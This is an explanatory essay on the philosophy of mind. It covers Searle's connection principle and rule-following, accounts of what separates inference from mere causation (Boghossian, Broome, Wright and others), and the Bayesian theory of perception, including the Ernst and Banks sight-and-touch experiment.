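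Chomsky had written in 1976 that the systems behind human action might be "beyond the reach of conscious introspection". His commentary, *Accessibility "in principle"* (1990), accused Searle of giving introspection a special authority, as if we watched our own minds with an "inner eye". Searle denied this, saying that people often know their own conscious states badly and that his claim concerned what mental states are, not how we find out about them. His reply answers the accusation but gives linguists little reason to change what they do. Chomsky had already been willing to give up the word "knowledge", and Block thought that few cognitive scientists cared whether their rules were mental as long as the brain represented them. But Searle's argument also applies to representation, so they cannot ignore it entirely.

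### Why the possibility of consciousness should matter

In *What Is The Connection Principle?* (1994), Fodor and Lepore ask why a state's potential to become conscious should affect what it is about. They complain that Searle's only argument is that he can't think of anything else that separates real intentionality from as-if intentionality. They say he has not explained why the difference should depend on consciousness any more than on the humidity.

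Fodor and Lepore also found it difficult to state a version of Searle's principle that was both plausible and at odds with cognitive science. Requiring only that somebody could consciously think of the rule is not enough, because linguists already do so. Linguists can also accept that speakers might be able to observe their own grammar at work, and a pill that made this possible would not refute their theories. Fodor and Lepore therefore took Searle to mean that each particular unconscious state could itself have been conscious.

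They thought having a word on the tip of one's tongue might be a counterexample. People who cannot quite recall a word often guess others with the same first letter and number of syllables. On one theory, each word we know has its own inner state, which becomes conscious when its activity passes a threshold. The state has very different effects above and below the threshold. Almost having a word and consciously remembering it might therefore be different events, neither of which could have been the other, just as a particular whisper perhaps could not have been a shout of the same words. If so, an unconscious state could have content even though it could not itself have been conscious.

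Fodor and Lepore admitted this was a technical objection. Searle's answer, *The connection principle and the ontology of the unconscious* (1994), avoids it by denying that a hidden state has to survive the change. González-Castán (1999), in *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality*, quotes Searle's explanation that talk of unconscious mental states is "talk of the causal powers of the system". González-Castán worries that by this standard a seed would be an unconscious tree, since it has the power to produce one. The comparison points to a gap in Searle's argument, because a brain state that can produce a thought about water need not already be about water.

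### A driver, a dog and a stone

The connection principle concerns mental states in general. Searle (1997), in *The Explanation of Cognition*, looks at rules in particular, and starts with an ordinary case, a visitor to Britain who drives on the left. He lists eight features of such behaviour:

1. The content of the rule helps to cause what the driver does.
2. The rule is a standard for her, so she counts driving on the right as a mistake.
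3. She follows this rule and not another that predicts the same behaviour. In a British car, "Keep the steering wheel nearest the centre line" would also put her on the left, but it is not her rule.
4. She is conscious of the rule or could become conscious of it, even once it has become a habit.
5. The rule contains only concepts that she has.
6. She can choose to break the rule. Even if she wants to obey it, she still has to do so.
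7. She interprets the rule and weighs it against other considerations, so she swerves around a pothole or a parked car.
8. The rule operates in real time. She is applying it for as long as it influences her driving.

Searle compares the driver with his dog, who is good at catching tennis balls that bounce off a wall. He is criticizing the approach of David Marr, a vision scientist who distinguished a system's task, the procedure it uses to perform the task, and the hardware that carries out the procedure. Searle says that, on this approach, the dog unconsciously follows a rule such as this: jump so that the ball's angle of reflection equals its angle of incidence, and put your mouth where the ball's curved path will be, given the speed of impact, the ball's elasticity and air resistance.

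Searle finds only two of his eight features clearly present when a rule is used to explain the dog's jump. The rule is supposed to cause the jump, and to be this particular rule rather than an equivalent one. But it is not a standard for the dog, who could never become conscious of it and has no concept of elasticity. The dog does not choose whether to apply the rule or interpret it in light of other considerations, and the rule seems to work instantaneously. Searle doubts that a rule could have these two features without the other six. He prefers to say that the dog is trying to catch the ball, and that neurons and muscles explain how it does so.

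The stone is meant to show how little it takes to describe something as a computer. If it falls from a cliff, the distance it has fallen after *t* seconds, ignoring air resistance, is

s = ½gt²,

where *g* is about 9.8 metres per second squared. After three seconds it has fallen about 44 metres. One could say that the stone's task is to compute this function, that it has a procedure for doing so, and that rock and air are its hardware. If that were enough for computation, everything would compute, and it would explain nothing to say that a dog's brain does.

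Cognitive scientists reply that the stone fits the formula without computing anything, because it contains no representations to compute with. Searle answers that nothing inside an ordinary computer is a symbol or representation either, until someone treats it as one. If we timed the stone's fall and used the result to calculate the height of the cliff, we would be using the stone as a computer, though its fall would be no different. If computation in the brain also depends on an outside interpreter, it cannot explain what the dog does. If it doesn't depend on one, Searle thinks someone inside must carry out the steps intentionally, so the explanation again relies on the little man.

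The stone fits a rule without being guided by it, but it is less clear that computers and brains do the same. Cutting the carry connection in a decimal calculator would change its answers whether or not anyone read the display. Hobbs makes a similar point about programs that store explicit rules: "The rules really are there in the data structures". Searle can still say that the stored rules mean something only to us. But he considers only an interpreter outside the system or a little man inside it, which leaves out Dennett's committees of ever simpler components.

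Searle required much more than guidance, as his disagreement with Davies shows. When we turn our heads, a reflex turns our eyes by an equal amount in the opposite direction, which keeps the image on the retina steady. Davies argued that the reflex could count as tacit knowledge of a rule, because it turns representations of head speed into representations of eye speed and a single mechanism explains all the transitions. Searle thought the reflex was only a mechanism, and that we could describe it in computational terms just as we could describe the stomach. In his view, the eyes move as they do because of how the visual system is built, and animals with steady images were more likely to survive.

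Millikan would have taken this history to show what the reflex is for. Searle held that even hearts have functions only relative to our interests. Dennett objected that, on this view, aeroplane wings are really for flying but eagles' wings are not. If Dennett is right, the reflex could have a standard of success, though not one that the eye applies to itself.

### Which features any rule-follower needs

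Searle's two surviving features describe guidance, and researchers can test for both. If the visitor brought a French car, with its steering wheel on the left, to Britain, the centre-line rule would put her on the wrong side of the road. We could tell which rule guided her by watching where she drove. Following a rule in the full sense also requires that the rule be a standard for the follower, which is the point of the normativity argument.

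Freedom to break a rule matters less outside deliberate action. A woman who knows her sums well may be unable to avoid thinking of 15 when she sees 8 + 7, though she can refuse to write it down. English speakers cannot choose to hear "Who do you wanna meet Bill?" as normal. Some rules, unlike the rule of the road, do not give way to other considerations. A chess player does not move her bishop off its diagonal to avoid a coffee stain. Wittgenstein also argued that no one could follow a rule unless interpretation stopped somewhere. The real-time test excludes hardly anything, since every brain process takes time.

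Whether a follower has the right concepts depends on how we state the rule. A child who changes "sleeped" to "slept" need not have the concept of a past tense, but she must be able to tell that one form is right and the other wrong. Ludwig and Block give good grounds to think that the argument for the connection principle fails. If it does, the best reason to require consciousness seems to be that a follower must recognise her mistakes, which people often do without being able to state the rule. It would then remain an open question whether a machine could recognise a mistake without being conscious. If the connection principle is true, a machine that isn't conscious could not do so, however well it explained and corrected its answers.

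Searle thought that even fully conscious reasoning need not follow rules. Before the American election of 1996, he believed that Bill Clinton would win if he carried California, and the polls persuaded him that Clinton would carry it, so he concluded that Clinton would win. This is modus ponens, the inference of *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*". Searle denied that he had followed a rule of modus ponens, consciously or unconsciously. In his view, he had simply seen that the conclusion followed, and the rule describes inferences that are valid without it. If he is right, proving that a brain process follows no rules would not prove that it draws no inferences.

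## What separates an inference from a mere cause, 2008 to 2020

Searle believed he had concluded that Clinton would win simply by seeing that this followed from his premises. Other philosophers have tried to say what such "seeing" involves, and whether anything that cannot do it can infer. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, starts from a thought that anyone might have on waking up:

1. It rained in the night.
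2. If it rained in the night, the streets are wet.
3. So the streets are wet.

In an inference, believing the premises causes the thinker to believe the conclusion, but one belief can also cause another by mere association. Boghossian describes a depressed man who often thinks he is having a lot of fun, which always makes him think there is a great deal of suffering in the world. He has not inferred the second thought from the first, so inference must require more than causation.

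### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

The logician Gottlob Frege said that to infer is to judge something because we know other truths that justify it. This definition excludes too much, since people also infer from false premises and draw conclusions their premises do not support. Boghossian's "taking condition" therefore requires only that the thinker take her premises to support her conclusion and draw the conclusion because of this.

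The depressed man does not meet this condition, because he does not take his fun to support anything. A gambler who sees a long run of red and infers that black is due does meet it. She takes the run to support her conclusion, so she is reasoning, though badly.

The condition also seems to explain why we hold people responsible for their inferences. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, points out that we blame people for jumping to conclusions but not for bad digestion, because they cannot control digestion directly. He thinks this blame makes sense only if inferring is something people do, with the aim of working out what they have reason to believe and some view of how to do that. Taking the premises to support the conclusion provides this view.

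On these grounds Boghossian denies that visual systems, animals and machines infer. When a machine reasons badly, he says, we blame only the people who designed, built or used it, if anyone. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith had argued that a bird, the piping plover, reasons. It pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, but stops doing this for an animal it has learned is harmless. Kornblith counted this as reasoning because the bird's inner states interact on the basis of their content. Boghossian replied that the depressed man's thoughts also interact on the basis of their content. But he added that we can choose which notion of inference to study, and that he had chosen the one that matters in the theory of knowledge. A psychologist with other interests could choose Kornblith's.

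### Carroll's regress

It is natural to suppose that taking the premises to support the conclusion is a further belief. In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise that shows why such a belief cannot work as an extra premise. Suppose that the person who thinks about the rain also believes:

4. If 1 and 2 are true, then 3 is true.

If she needs this as a premise, her argument has three premises instead of two. By the taking condition, she must take all three to support her conclusion, so she also needs to believe:

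5. If 1, 2 and 4 are true, then 3 is true.

She then has four premises and needs a sixth statement to connect them with the conclusion, and so on without end. Every statement is true, but however many she accepts, she never concludes that the streets are wet. At some point she has to draw the conclusion from the premises, which is different from accepting another premise.

McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, add that the inference would be reasonable only if this further belief were reasonable too. Suppose a detective finds the butler's fingerprints on a weapon and infers that he committed the murder. She cannot see or hear that the fingerprints support this conclusion. Presumably she infers it from a general principle about fingerprints and weapons, but for that inference she needs another belief about what supports what.

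### Four conditions and a calculator

If the thinker does not need another premise, perhaps she needs to follow a rule, in this case modus ponens. Boghossian favours this idea, but it explains inference only if we understand what following a rule is. In *Epistemic Rules*, Boghossian (2008) warns that we can judge people by a rule they are not following. Suppose Nora bets all her money on 36 on a hunch. We can criticise her for believing something without evidence, even though she was not following any rule. Similarly, we can mark a machine's answers right or wrong without supposing that it follows the rule we mark them by.

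Boghossian (2012), in *Blind Rule-Following*, considers a man who has adopted the rule of answering every email that needs a reply as soon as it arrives. If a scientist had secretly programmed his brain to make him answer emails at once, he would not be following the rule, though perhaps his brain would be. Boghossian gives four conditions that a person meets when she follows a rule of the form "If C, do A":

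- **Acceptance:** she has somehow accepted the rule.
- **Correctness:** relative to that acceptance, she acts correctly if C is the case and she does A.
- **Explanation:** her acceptance of the rule explains why she does A.
- **Rationalization:** her acceptance of the rule makes sense of her doing A, because the rule is her reason.

Rationalization does not require a good rule. Someone who follows the gambler's mistaken rule has a reason for betting on black, but that reason does not justify the bet.

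According to Boghossian, subpersonal rule-following needs only the first three conditions. A calculator has "internalised" the rule for addition through its programming, and this explains its answers. But the rule is not its reason for giving them, because a calculator does not act for reasons. Subpersonal rule-following, in his sense, is therefore guidance by a rule together with a standard of correctness.

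The standard for correct answers is the harder part to find inside the machine. As Kripke argued, a calculator's wiring does not determine which of its answers are mistakes, and a brain has no programmers whose intentions could determine this.

The fourth condition is less demanding than the one Baker and Hacker set, because Boghossian allows that people follow rules they could not state precisely, such as moral ones.

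### Why nobody seems able to follow a rule

Suppose that the man accepted the email rule by forming a general intention, as Wright had proposed in answer to Kripke. The intention does not mention any particular email. To act on it, he has to think that this is an email he has just received and conclude that he should answer it. This is an inference, and it relies on another rule, which is to conclude "do A" from "If C, do A" and C. If he accepted that rule by forming a second intention, he needs another inference to apply it, and so another rule, and so on without end, and he would never answer the email.

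Carroll's dialogue is usually read as raising a problem about how we can justify our rules of inference. Boghossian's regress would stop us from following any rule, including a fallacious one. He traces it to five claims that cannot all be true:

1. People can follow rules.
2. To follow a rule is to act on one's acceptance of it.
3. To accept a rule is to be in a state with a general content, such as an intention.
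4. Acting on a state with a general content requires an inference about what to do in the case at hand.
5. Inference involves following a rule.

The third claim is the obvious one to reject. Perhaps someone accepts modus ponens merely by being disposed to believe *q* when she believes *p* and "if *p* then *q*". Boghossian thinks Kripke's objections about mistakes and very long sums defeat this proposal, and he adds another. Suppose she considers such premises and is disposed to draw the conclusion but gets distracted. Her acceptance of modus ponens explains why she was disposed to draw it. Nothing explains itself, so her acceptance cannot be the disposition. A defender of dispositions could reply that a general disposition can explain a particular one, as shyness explains why someone is inclined to stay away from tonight's party. But accepting the rule is also supposed to give her a reason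 to draw the conclusion, and this reply does not show that a general disposition does that.

Attributing the rule to a subpersonal state does not help either. If the state represents the rule, something has to work out how the rule applies to the present case, and the regress starts again. If the state does not represent the rule, it is just a disposition. Subpersonal dispositions don't have to provide reasons, but they still face Kripke's objections.

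Boghossian called this an "antinomy of pure reason", a phrase he took from Kant. He thought we cannot explain how anyone follows a rule, but we also cannot deny that people do, because deduction depends on general rules and he had used it to reach his own conclusion. The only solution he could see was to reject the fourth claim and accept, without further explanation, that a general rule can be someone's reason for believing something.

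By 2018 Boghossian was more hopeful. He argued that a general intention can control what someone does without an inference, as when a tennis player intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right. He also suggested that a thinker need not infer that her premises support her conclusion, because she may have a vivid intellectual impression, or intuition, that they do. When she reasons quickly, she is not aware of such an impression, and he said that it then guides her tacitly. Similarly, people who unlock a phone while thinking about something else still grasp the steps, and they recall them if the phone does not respond.

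In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies disputes both answers. The tennis player plays a backhand because she believes the ball is coming to her left, and combining this belief with her intention looks very much like an unconscious inference. Smithies also argues that an intuition can justify a belief without needing justification itself because it is a conscious experience, which a tacit intuition is not. If Boghossian makes the state tacit to explain quick reasoning, he loses the feature that was supposed to stop the regress.

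### Seeming right

John Broome agrees with Boghossian that reasoning is following a rule, but thinks Boghossian gave up on dispositions too soon. In *Comments on Boghossian*, Broome (2012) proposes that to follow a rule is to act on a disposition to do something and to have it seem right to you. If you give 125 as the sum of 68 and 57, the answer seems right to you relative to the rule for addition, and you are disposed to withdraw it if you check and it no longer seems right. There is nothing to check if someone asks you to pick any number and you pick 125. Broome says this seeming is an attitude, not a feeling, and that it either consists in such dispositions or shows itself in them.

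A person can follow a rule in this sense without thinking that she has a reason to. Broome mentions someone who avoids the lines on the pavement. Stepping on one seems wrong to her, yet she may think the game is silly. A child could likewise reason without any idea of what a reason is.

Broome has to distinguish seeming right from being right, or nobody could make a mistake. He suggests that an answer is right relative to your rule if it would generally go on seeming right when you checked it several times. This works for someone who slips once, but it is less convincing for Smith, who regularly forgets to carry and gets 28 for 19 + 19. If Smith checks his answer by repeating the same procedure, 28 may seem right every time. Broome could say that Smith is following a different rule from the rest of us, but Kripke's sceptic says that too.

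### Wright's alternative

Crispin Wright rejects the taking condition and the fifth of Boghossian's claims. His *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"* (2013) considers what sort of state could give a thinker, or a part of her, the information that her premises support her conclusion. If the state covers all inferences of a certain form, she needs an inference to apply it to this one. If it covers only this inference, she needs a way to produce such a state for each of the countless inferences she could make, presumably by inferring it from something general. Wright concludes that at some level our thinking moves from one state to another with no approval of the move, and he sees no reason to deny that some of these moves are inferences.

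He himself proposes that someone infers a conclusion when she accepts the premises and moves to accepting the conclusion for the reason that she accepts the premises. He compares this with ordinary action. A woman who wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge goes to the kitchen. Her desire and her belief are her reasons. She does not need to believe that they are good reasons, and a child or a clever dog can act for reasons without having the concept of a reason.

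Wright denies that the woman follows a rule telling her to do what she believes will satisfy her desires. If she regularly failed to act in such ways, though nothing stopped her, we would have no grounds for saying she had those desires and beliefs. He thinks basic rules of inference work similarly. A child playing hide-and-seek sees her friend's bicycle against a tree, believes her friend would not leave it by her hiding place, and looks elsewhere. She does not consult the rule of modus tollens (from "if *p* then *q*" and "not *q*", conclude "not *p*"). But if she never drew such conclusions, we would doubt she had the beliefs.

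This explains valid inferences better than invalid ones, as Wright admits. Many people reason that since the streets are wet if it rained, and it did not rain, the streets must be dry. This is a mistake, because someone may have washed the streets. Nobody would doubt that these people still had beliefs if they stopped reasoning this way, so reasoning this way is not part of what it is to have beliefs. Their reasoning is an inference only if the premises were their reasons for the conclusion, and Wright does not explain what makes premises someone's reasons.

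### A paradox about inference

Ulf Hlobil argues in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference* that none of the three explains a more basic fact, which is that a speaker seems to contradict herself if she says "It rained, therefore the streets are wet, but that is not a good inference." This is puzzling because an inference is a move between thoughts, and it is not obvious how a move could contradict anything. The statement resembles an example from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it", though both parts could be true.

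The taking condition seems to solve the puzzle, since the speaker would be taking her premise both to support and not to support her conclusion. But Hlobil argues that Boghossian cannot say what kind of state taking is without restarting the regress. Broome's "seeming right" is too weak. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and someone who knows this can rationally deny what she seems to see. Wright would have to say that it is irrational to act for a reason one thinks is bad, which is true but raises the same puzzle about action. Hlobil offers no solution in this paper.

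McHugh and Way think we can explain the absurdity without the taking condition. Someone who draws a conclusion while denying that her premises support it is using a method she considers unreliable. That is irrational whether or not she also has contradictory beliefs. They compare the statement "It is raining, but I have no reason to believe so", which is just as odd. We can't explain its oddness by saying that every belief requires another belief about one's reasons for it, since that would require infinitely many beliefs, which nobody has.

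McHugh and Way accept the weaker claims that a thinker treats her premises as supporting her conclusion and that she commits herself to their supporting it. Someone can treat a plank as strong enough by walking across it, without thinking about its strength. The commitment means that others may criticise her inference if the premises do not support the conclusion, but not that a thought about support caused her to draw it.

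### Inferring without knowing why

Smithies argues that the taking condition does not separate inference from association, which was its purpose, because association can involve taking too. Suppose the depressed man believes that he is enjoying himself, and takes this to support the conclusion that suffering is widespread. Suppose also that his belief and the taking together cause him, by association, to believe that he is the King of Spain. This is not an inference. The same two states could also cause him, by association, to believe that the world is full of suffering. He would then believe the conclusion because he took his premise to support it, but he would not have inferred it. Boghossian could answer that the taking must cause the conclusion in the right way. But then the way of causing, rather than the taking, would distinguish inference from association, and his opponents can appeal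 to it too.

Smithies also gives examples of knowledge that seems to come from inference alone. A toddler hears the front door and says "Dada!", and a dog hears the door and fetches a ball. Neither is likely to have the concept of support, but it would be strange to deny that they know who is there. Someone may go to bed wondering whether a friend will cancel a bike ride because of the weather forecast, and wake up knowing that the friend will. We do not hold toddlers responsible for their conclusions, but we do not hold them responsible for their actions either, and they still act for reasons.

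Adults can also be mistaken about their own reasons. Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, imagines waiting in a post office queue and coming to believe that the clerk is kind. You are responding to her tone of voice, her face and the way she handles parcels, but you could not say so. In another case, you suddenly find pepperoni pizza disgusting without realising that you are responding to the salt, the grease, some arguments against eating meat and the fact that a person you dislike loves pepperoni.

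Siegel regards these as inferences because how reasonable the conclusion is depends on its basis, a dependence she calls the hallmark of inference. An enemy's taste is a poor reason for disliking a pizza, and a belief based on it is less reasonable as a result. Her cases count against Boghossian's remark that a person who reasons can become aware of why she moves from some beliefs to others. They do not show that subpersonal processes infer, since the person is the one who ends up with a more or less reasonable belief. Siegel sets aside processes in early vision whose states cannot justify beliefs, even if psychologists have good reason to call those processes inferences.

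### Rules built into the architecture

Most of these philosophers began with what makes a conclusion reasonable. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) begin with psychology and ask how inference and association work differently in the mind. They claim that one difference is how each can change. If you learn that bananas are really red and that someone has been tricking you with painted ones, you will stop inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana. An association does not respond to evidence in this way. If an experiment has led you to think of the sun exploding whenever you think of the American president, learning that the two are unrelated will not break the link. You would have to repeatedly experience one without the other.

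Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also hold that inference depends on the structure of thoughts. Parts of the sentence "Bananas are often yellow", such as "bananas" and "yellow", contribute to its meaning, and there are wrong ways to divide it, such as "bana" and "nas a". But you can cut a picture of a banana anywhere, and each piece still shows part of the scene. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum assume that thoughts are structured like sentences. A mind can then have a rule that leads from any thought of the form "X is an AN" to "X is an N", for example from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow".

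This account avoids Carroll's regress because the mind does not need to represent the rule. A rule is built into a system's architecture if, other things being equal, whenever a representation satisfies the "if" part of the rule, the system then produces one that satisfies the "then" part. Memory limits or damage to neurons can prevent this, but the person's beliefs and desires cannot. Someone who dreads a conclusion can avoid thinking about the premises, but she can't attend to them with a clear head and decide not to draw the conclusion.

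Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call a transition from one state to another a bare inferential transition if it meets three conditions:

- Both states have sentence-like structure.
- The two states satisfy the "if" and "then" parts of a rule built into the architecture, and do so because of their structure.
- Nothing else intervenes to cause the transition.

A system that went from "It is raining" to "The streets are wet" as a fixed routine would not meet these conditions, because its rule would be about rain and streets rather than the structure of the representations. The same goes for someone who passes straight from "Apples are red" to "Apples are coloured". According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, she infers the second thought from the first only if she also thinks that whatever is red is coloured. If she doesn't, they consider the two thoughts merely associated and predict that repeated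 experience could break the link.

### Evidence for unconscious logic

The best evidence for such transitions comes from a 2012 experiment by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues, which Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe. People saw a statement of the form "If *p* then *q*" for two and a half seconds. Then *p* appeared for a twentieth of a second, between other images that kept them from noticing it. Afterwards they responded more readily to *q*, as if they had already drawn the conclusion. When *q* appeared instead, they did not respond more readily to *p*, which does not follow from *q* and the statement. In both cases the first statement had contained *p* and *q*, so merely having seen the words cannot explain the difference.

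This result is hard to explain if associations work equally well in both directions, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum believe they ideally do. But reading "if *p* then *q*" might create a temporary one-way link, which would produce the same result. In a second study they cite, people judged either whether a conclusion followed from the premises or whether it was believable. When a valid argument led to an absurd conclusion, such as that a feather is heavy, people judged believability more slowly and less accurately, but their judgments about whether the conclusion followed hardly changed. People seem to have worked out what followed even when they were asked about believability.

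Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum find unconscious inference in social psychology too. People who go through an unpleasant initiation to join a group often like it more than people who join without one. Association should make them like it less, by linking the group with unpleasant feelings. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that a new member unconsciously reasons that he would be stupid to suffer for a worthless group, that he is not stupid, and that the group must therefore be good. They note in support that the effect disappears in people with low self-esteem, who lack the second premise. However, the experiments measured attitudes, so the argument is a reconstruction.

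On this account, a rule built into the architecture provides an implicit kind of taking, since the person draws the conclusion because of the rule. A logician who believes modus ponens is invalid will still make such transitions, though she would disown them if she noticed. Most people are disposed to endorse theirs by thinking "*p*, therefore *q*". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use the term "rich inferential transitions" for those a person would endorse, and say that these meet the taking condition explicitly, though neither kind has to be conscious.

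Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum set Kripke's doubts aside, but the phrase "other things being equal" leaves some of those doubts open, since a sceptic can say that the rule in someone's architecture is modus ponens for short premises only. They accept that it may be partly indeterminate which rules a mind contains. This indeterminacy matters little in an experiment with two short statements, but it means that the architecture alone may not determine what counts as a mistake.

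### What a non-human system would need

Suppose a machine or an animal has states corresponding to "It rained in the night" and "If it rained in the night, the streets are wet", and these lead to a state corresponding to "The streets are wet". Boghossian would say it has inferred this only if it was trying to find out what it had reason to believe, took the first two states to support the third, and could have done otherwise. We would also have to be willing to hold it responsible for the result, instead of its designers, and the transition itself could not show whether these conditions were met.

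Broome's requirements are easier to test. The conclusion must seem right to the system relative to a rule, and the system must be disposed to withdraw the conclusion if it no longer seems right when checked. Because Broome explains seeming right in terms of dispositions, not feelings, he gives no reason why an unconscious machine could not meet these requirements. He also requires the system to relate what it does to one rule rather than another. The memory that stores each binary digit three times and corrects the odd one out fails this requirement because it cannot distinguish between rules, although it may seem to meet the others.

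For Wright, the system must accept the premises and accept the conclusion for that reason. Whether it accepts anything depends on what else it does. If a system produced "The streets are wet" but never acted on this or inferred anything from it, we would have little reason to say it believed it. McHugh and Way require somewhat more, since they regard inference as an exercise of agency aimed at finding out what is true. Siegel would ask whether the resulting state could be reasonable or unreasonable, and whether this depended on the states that led to it. Smithies allows that dogs infer, but suggests that a state can belong to a whole creature, not just to one of its parts, only if the creature could become conscious of the state's content. If so, a machine could infer only if it could be conscious, as Searle holds.

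Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's conditions concern only how the system works, and don't require responsibility, consciousness or agency. Researchers could test a system by replacing rain and streets with unfamiliar subjects and seeing whether it still drew the conclusion. They would also have to look inside it for representations with the right structure, since a system without them might give the same answers. The sentences a language model writes while working toward an answer have this structure, but the internal states that produce them may or may not have it.

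Even this account gives limited support to Helmholtz and Rock. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that early perceptual systems contain processes that obey rules and are not associations, but that these processes are not inferences either, because their rules are not logical. If the visual system multiplies an estimate of distance by an estimate of angle, it is guided by a rule, but it infers in their sense only if those estimates have the structure of sentences. Ludwig and Munroe would also deny that such processes are inferences, but on the basis of the taking condition, which they use to argue against unconscious inference in perception.

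## Whether the perceiving brain makes Bayesian inferences, 2002 to 2020

Helmholtz compared perception to inference, but the comparison did not predict any measurements. Many psychologists now hold a more exact theory, that the perceptual system weighs uncertain evidence by the rules of probability. The theory predicts how much people rely on sight and how much on touch, and an experiment published in 2002 found these predictions nearly correct. Philosophers still disagree about whether weighing evidence in this way counts as inference.

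### Bumps, dents and blocks

Bayes' rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, states how evidence *e* should change the probability of a hypothesis *h*:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e).

P(*h*), the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence comes in. P(*e* | *h*), the likelihood, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(*e*) is the overall probability of the evidence. The result, P(*h* | *e*), is the posterior.

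Suppose you see a grey disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom. It could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. If light comes from above 80% of the time, a bump will look like this with probability 0.8 and a dent with probability 0.2. If bumps and dents are equally common, the posterior probability of a bump is

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

People do see such discs as bumps. Rescorla (2025), a philosopher who defends the Bayesian theory in *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, says this is because the visual system has a prior that favours light from above.

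Bayes' rule also covers the combination of two measurements. Suppose someone looks at a block while holding it. By sight it seems to be 10 centimetres tall, and by touch 12. Sight is more reliable here. Its estimates have a variance of 1 and those of touch a variance of 4, where the variance is the average squared distance of repeated estimates from their mean. If the errors of the two senses are independent and follow the bell-shaped normal curve, and no height was more probable than another beforehand, the posterior peaks at a weighted average. Each weight is proportional to 1 divided by the variance, which gives 1 for sight and 0.25 for touch. Dividing both by their total of 1.25 gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the best estimate is

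0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.4 cm,

with a variance of 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. This is more reliable than either sense alone. A simple average of the two heights would be 11 centimetres, with a variance of 1.25, so a person who gave her senses equal weight would do better to ignore her hand.

### A ridge that people saw and felt

Ernst and Banks (2002) tested whether people combine sight and touch in this way. Four people judged the height of a simulated raised bar about 55 millimetres tall. They saw it through stereo glasses as a pattern of dots in depth, and felt it through two devices that pushed back against the thumb and index finger. Because the bar was simulated, the experimenters could present one height to the eyes and another to the hand. They could also make sight less reliable by shifting the dots randomly in depth.

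They began by measuring each sense separately. People saw or felt two bars, one after the other, for a second each, and said which was taller. By touch, they picked the taller bar 84% of the time when the heights differed by about 8.5%, or just under 5 millimetres. To do as well by sight, they needed a difference of 4% when the image was clear and 20% when it was noisiest. The variance of each sense is proportional to the square of this threshold, so the best weight for sight is about 0.82 with the clear image and about 0.15 with the noisiest one.

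People then used both senses together, and in one of the two bars the seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 millimetres. A bar that looked 58 millimetres tall and felt 52 should have seemed as tall as an ordinary bar of about 57 millimetres when the image was clear, and of about 53 when it was noisiest. The results were close to these predictions. People also distinguished heights better with both senses than with either alone, by about the predicted amount. They received no feedback, and none noticed that the heights conflicted. Because the noise changed at random from trial to trial, their perceptual systems must have adjusted the weights within a second.

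The experiment is convincing, despite having only four participants, because the measurements of each sense left nothing in the model to adjust afterwards. Other Bayesian explanations are more flexible. When people lift two objects of equal weight, the smaller one feels heavier, though we expect larger things to weigh more. Rescorla cites a Bayesian model that explains this apparent violation of Bayes' rule as the result of estimating densities. If theorists can choose the priors after seeing the results, a good fit is weaker evidence. The 2002 result also has a limited scope. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) note that studies finding nearly optimal combination used objects that people saw and felt in the same place. Ernst and Banks suspected that people might disregard one sense if the conflict between the senses were much larger.

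### The case for literal inference

Some philosophers conclude that the brain really does make inferences. Ludwig and Munroe quote Jakob Hohwy, who writes that "the brain infers the causes of its sensory input using Bayes' rule", and Andy Clark, who writes that the nervous system may approximate "a genuine version of Bayesian inference". Hohwy and Clark defend predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and revises its model of the world when the predictions are wrong. Fodor wrote in 1984 that perception does not differ in kind from what happens in Sherlock Holmes's head when he identifies a criminal from a cigar band. Rescorla agrees that perception involves inferences but ascribes them to the perceptual system, not to the perceiver, who knows nothing about them.

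Kiefer's *Literal Perceptual Inference* (2017) gives the most detailed argument. He adopts Harman's account of inference, on which a thinker revises all her beliefs together so that they fit one another and the evidence, while changing as few as possible. Kiefer argues that certain neural networks do exactly this. His main example is a 1983 design by Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski, in which each unit stands for a hypothesis and is either on (true) or off (false). The probability that a unit is on is the probability the network assigns to its hypothesis.

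These units can apply Bayes' rule because, in logarithms, the rule is an addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio.

For the disc, bumps and dents are equally common, so the prior odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0. The shading is four times as likely to come from a bump as from a dent, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. In a simple version of the network, the unit for "bump" receives an input of 1.39 from the unit for the shading. It then switches on with probability

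1 / (1 + e^−1.39) ≈ 0.8,

which is the posterior. In the full network many units influence one another, and the whole settles towards a state in which they conflict as little as possible with each other and with the input. Kiefer identifies this with Harman's increase in coherence.

Kiefer also answers those who expect more of an inference. The network may meet Boghossian's taking condition if the condition requires only a disposition to draw such conclusions, but Kiefer rejects the condition if it requires deliberate, conscious thought, since people sometimes wake from a nap with the solution to a problem. His account also doesn't imply that everyone reasons well. When people are told how accurate a medical test is, they often forget to ask how rare the disease is. Kiefer suggests that they reason correctly but misrepresent the problem as one in which half of the people tested have the disease.

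Unlike Rescorla, Kiefer thinks that the perceiver herself makes these inferences, because perception can draw on her general knowledge of the world. The Ponzo illusion poses a difficulty for his view, since the upper bar still looks longer to someone who has measured both bars and found them equal. He could say that the visual evidence outweighs what she knows, but he would then have to explain why measuring the bars has so little effect on how they look.

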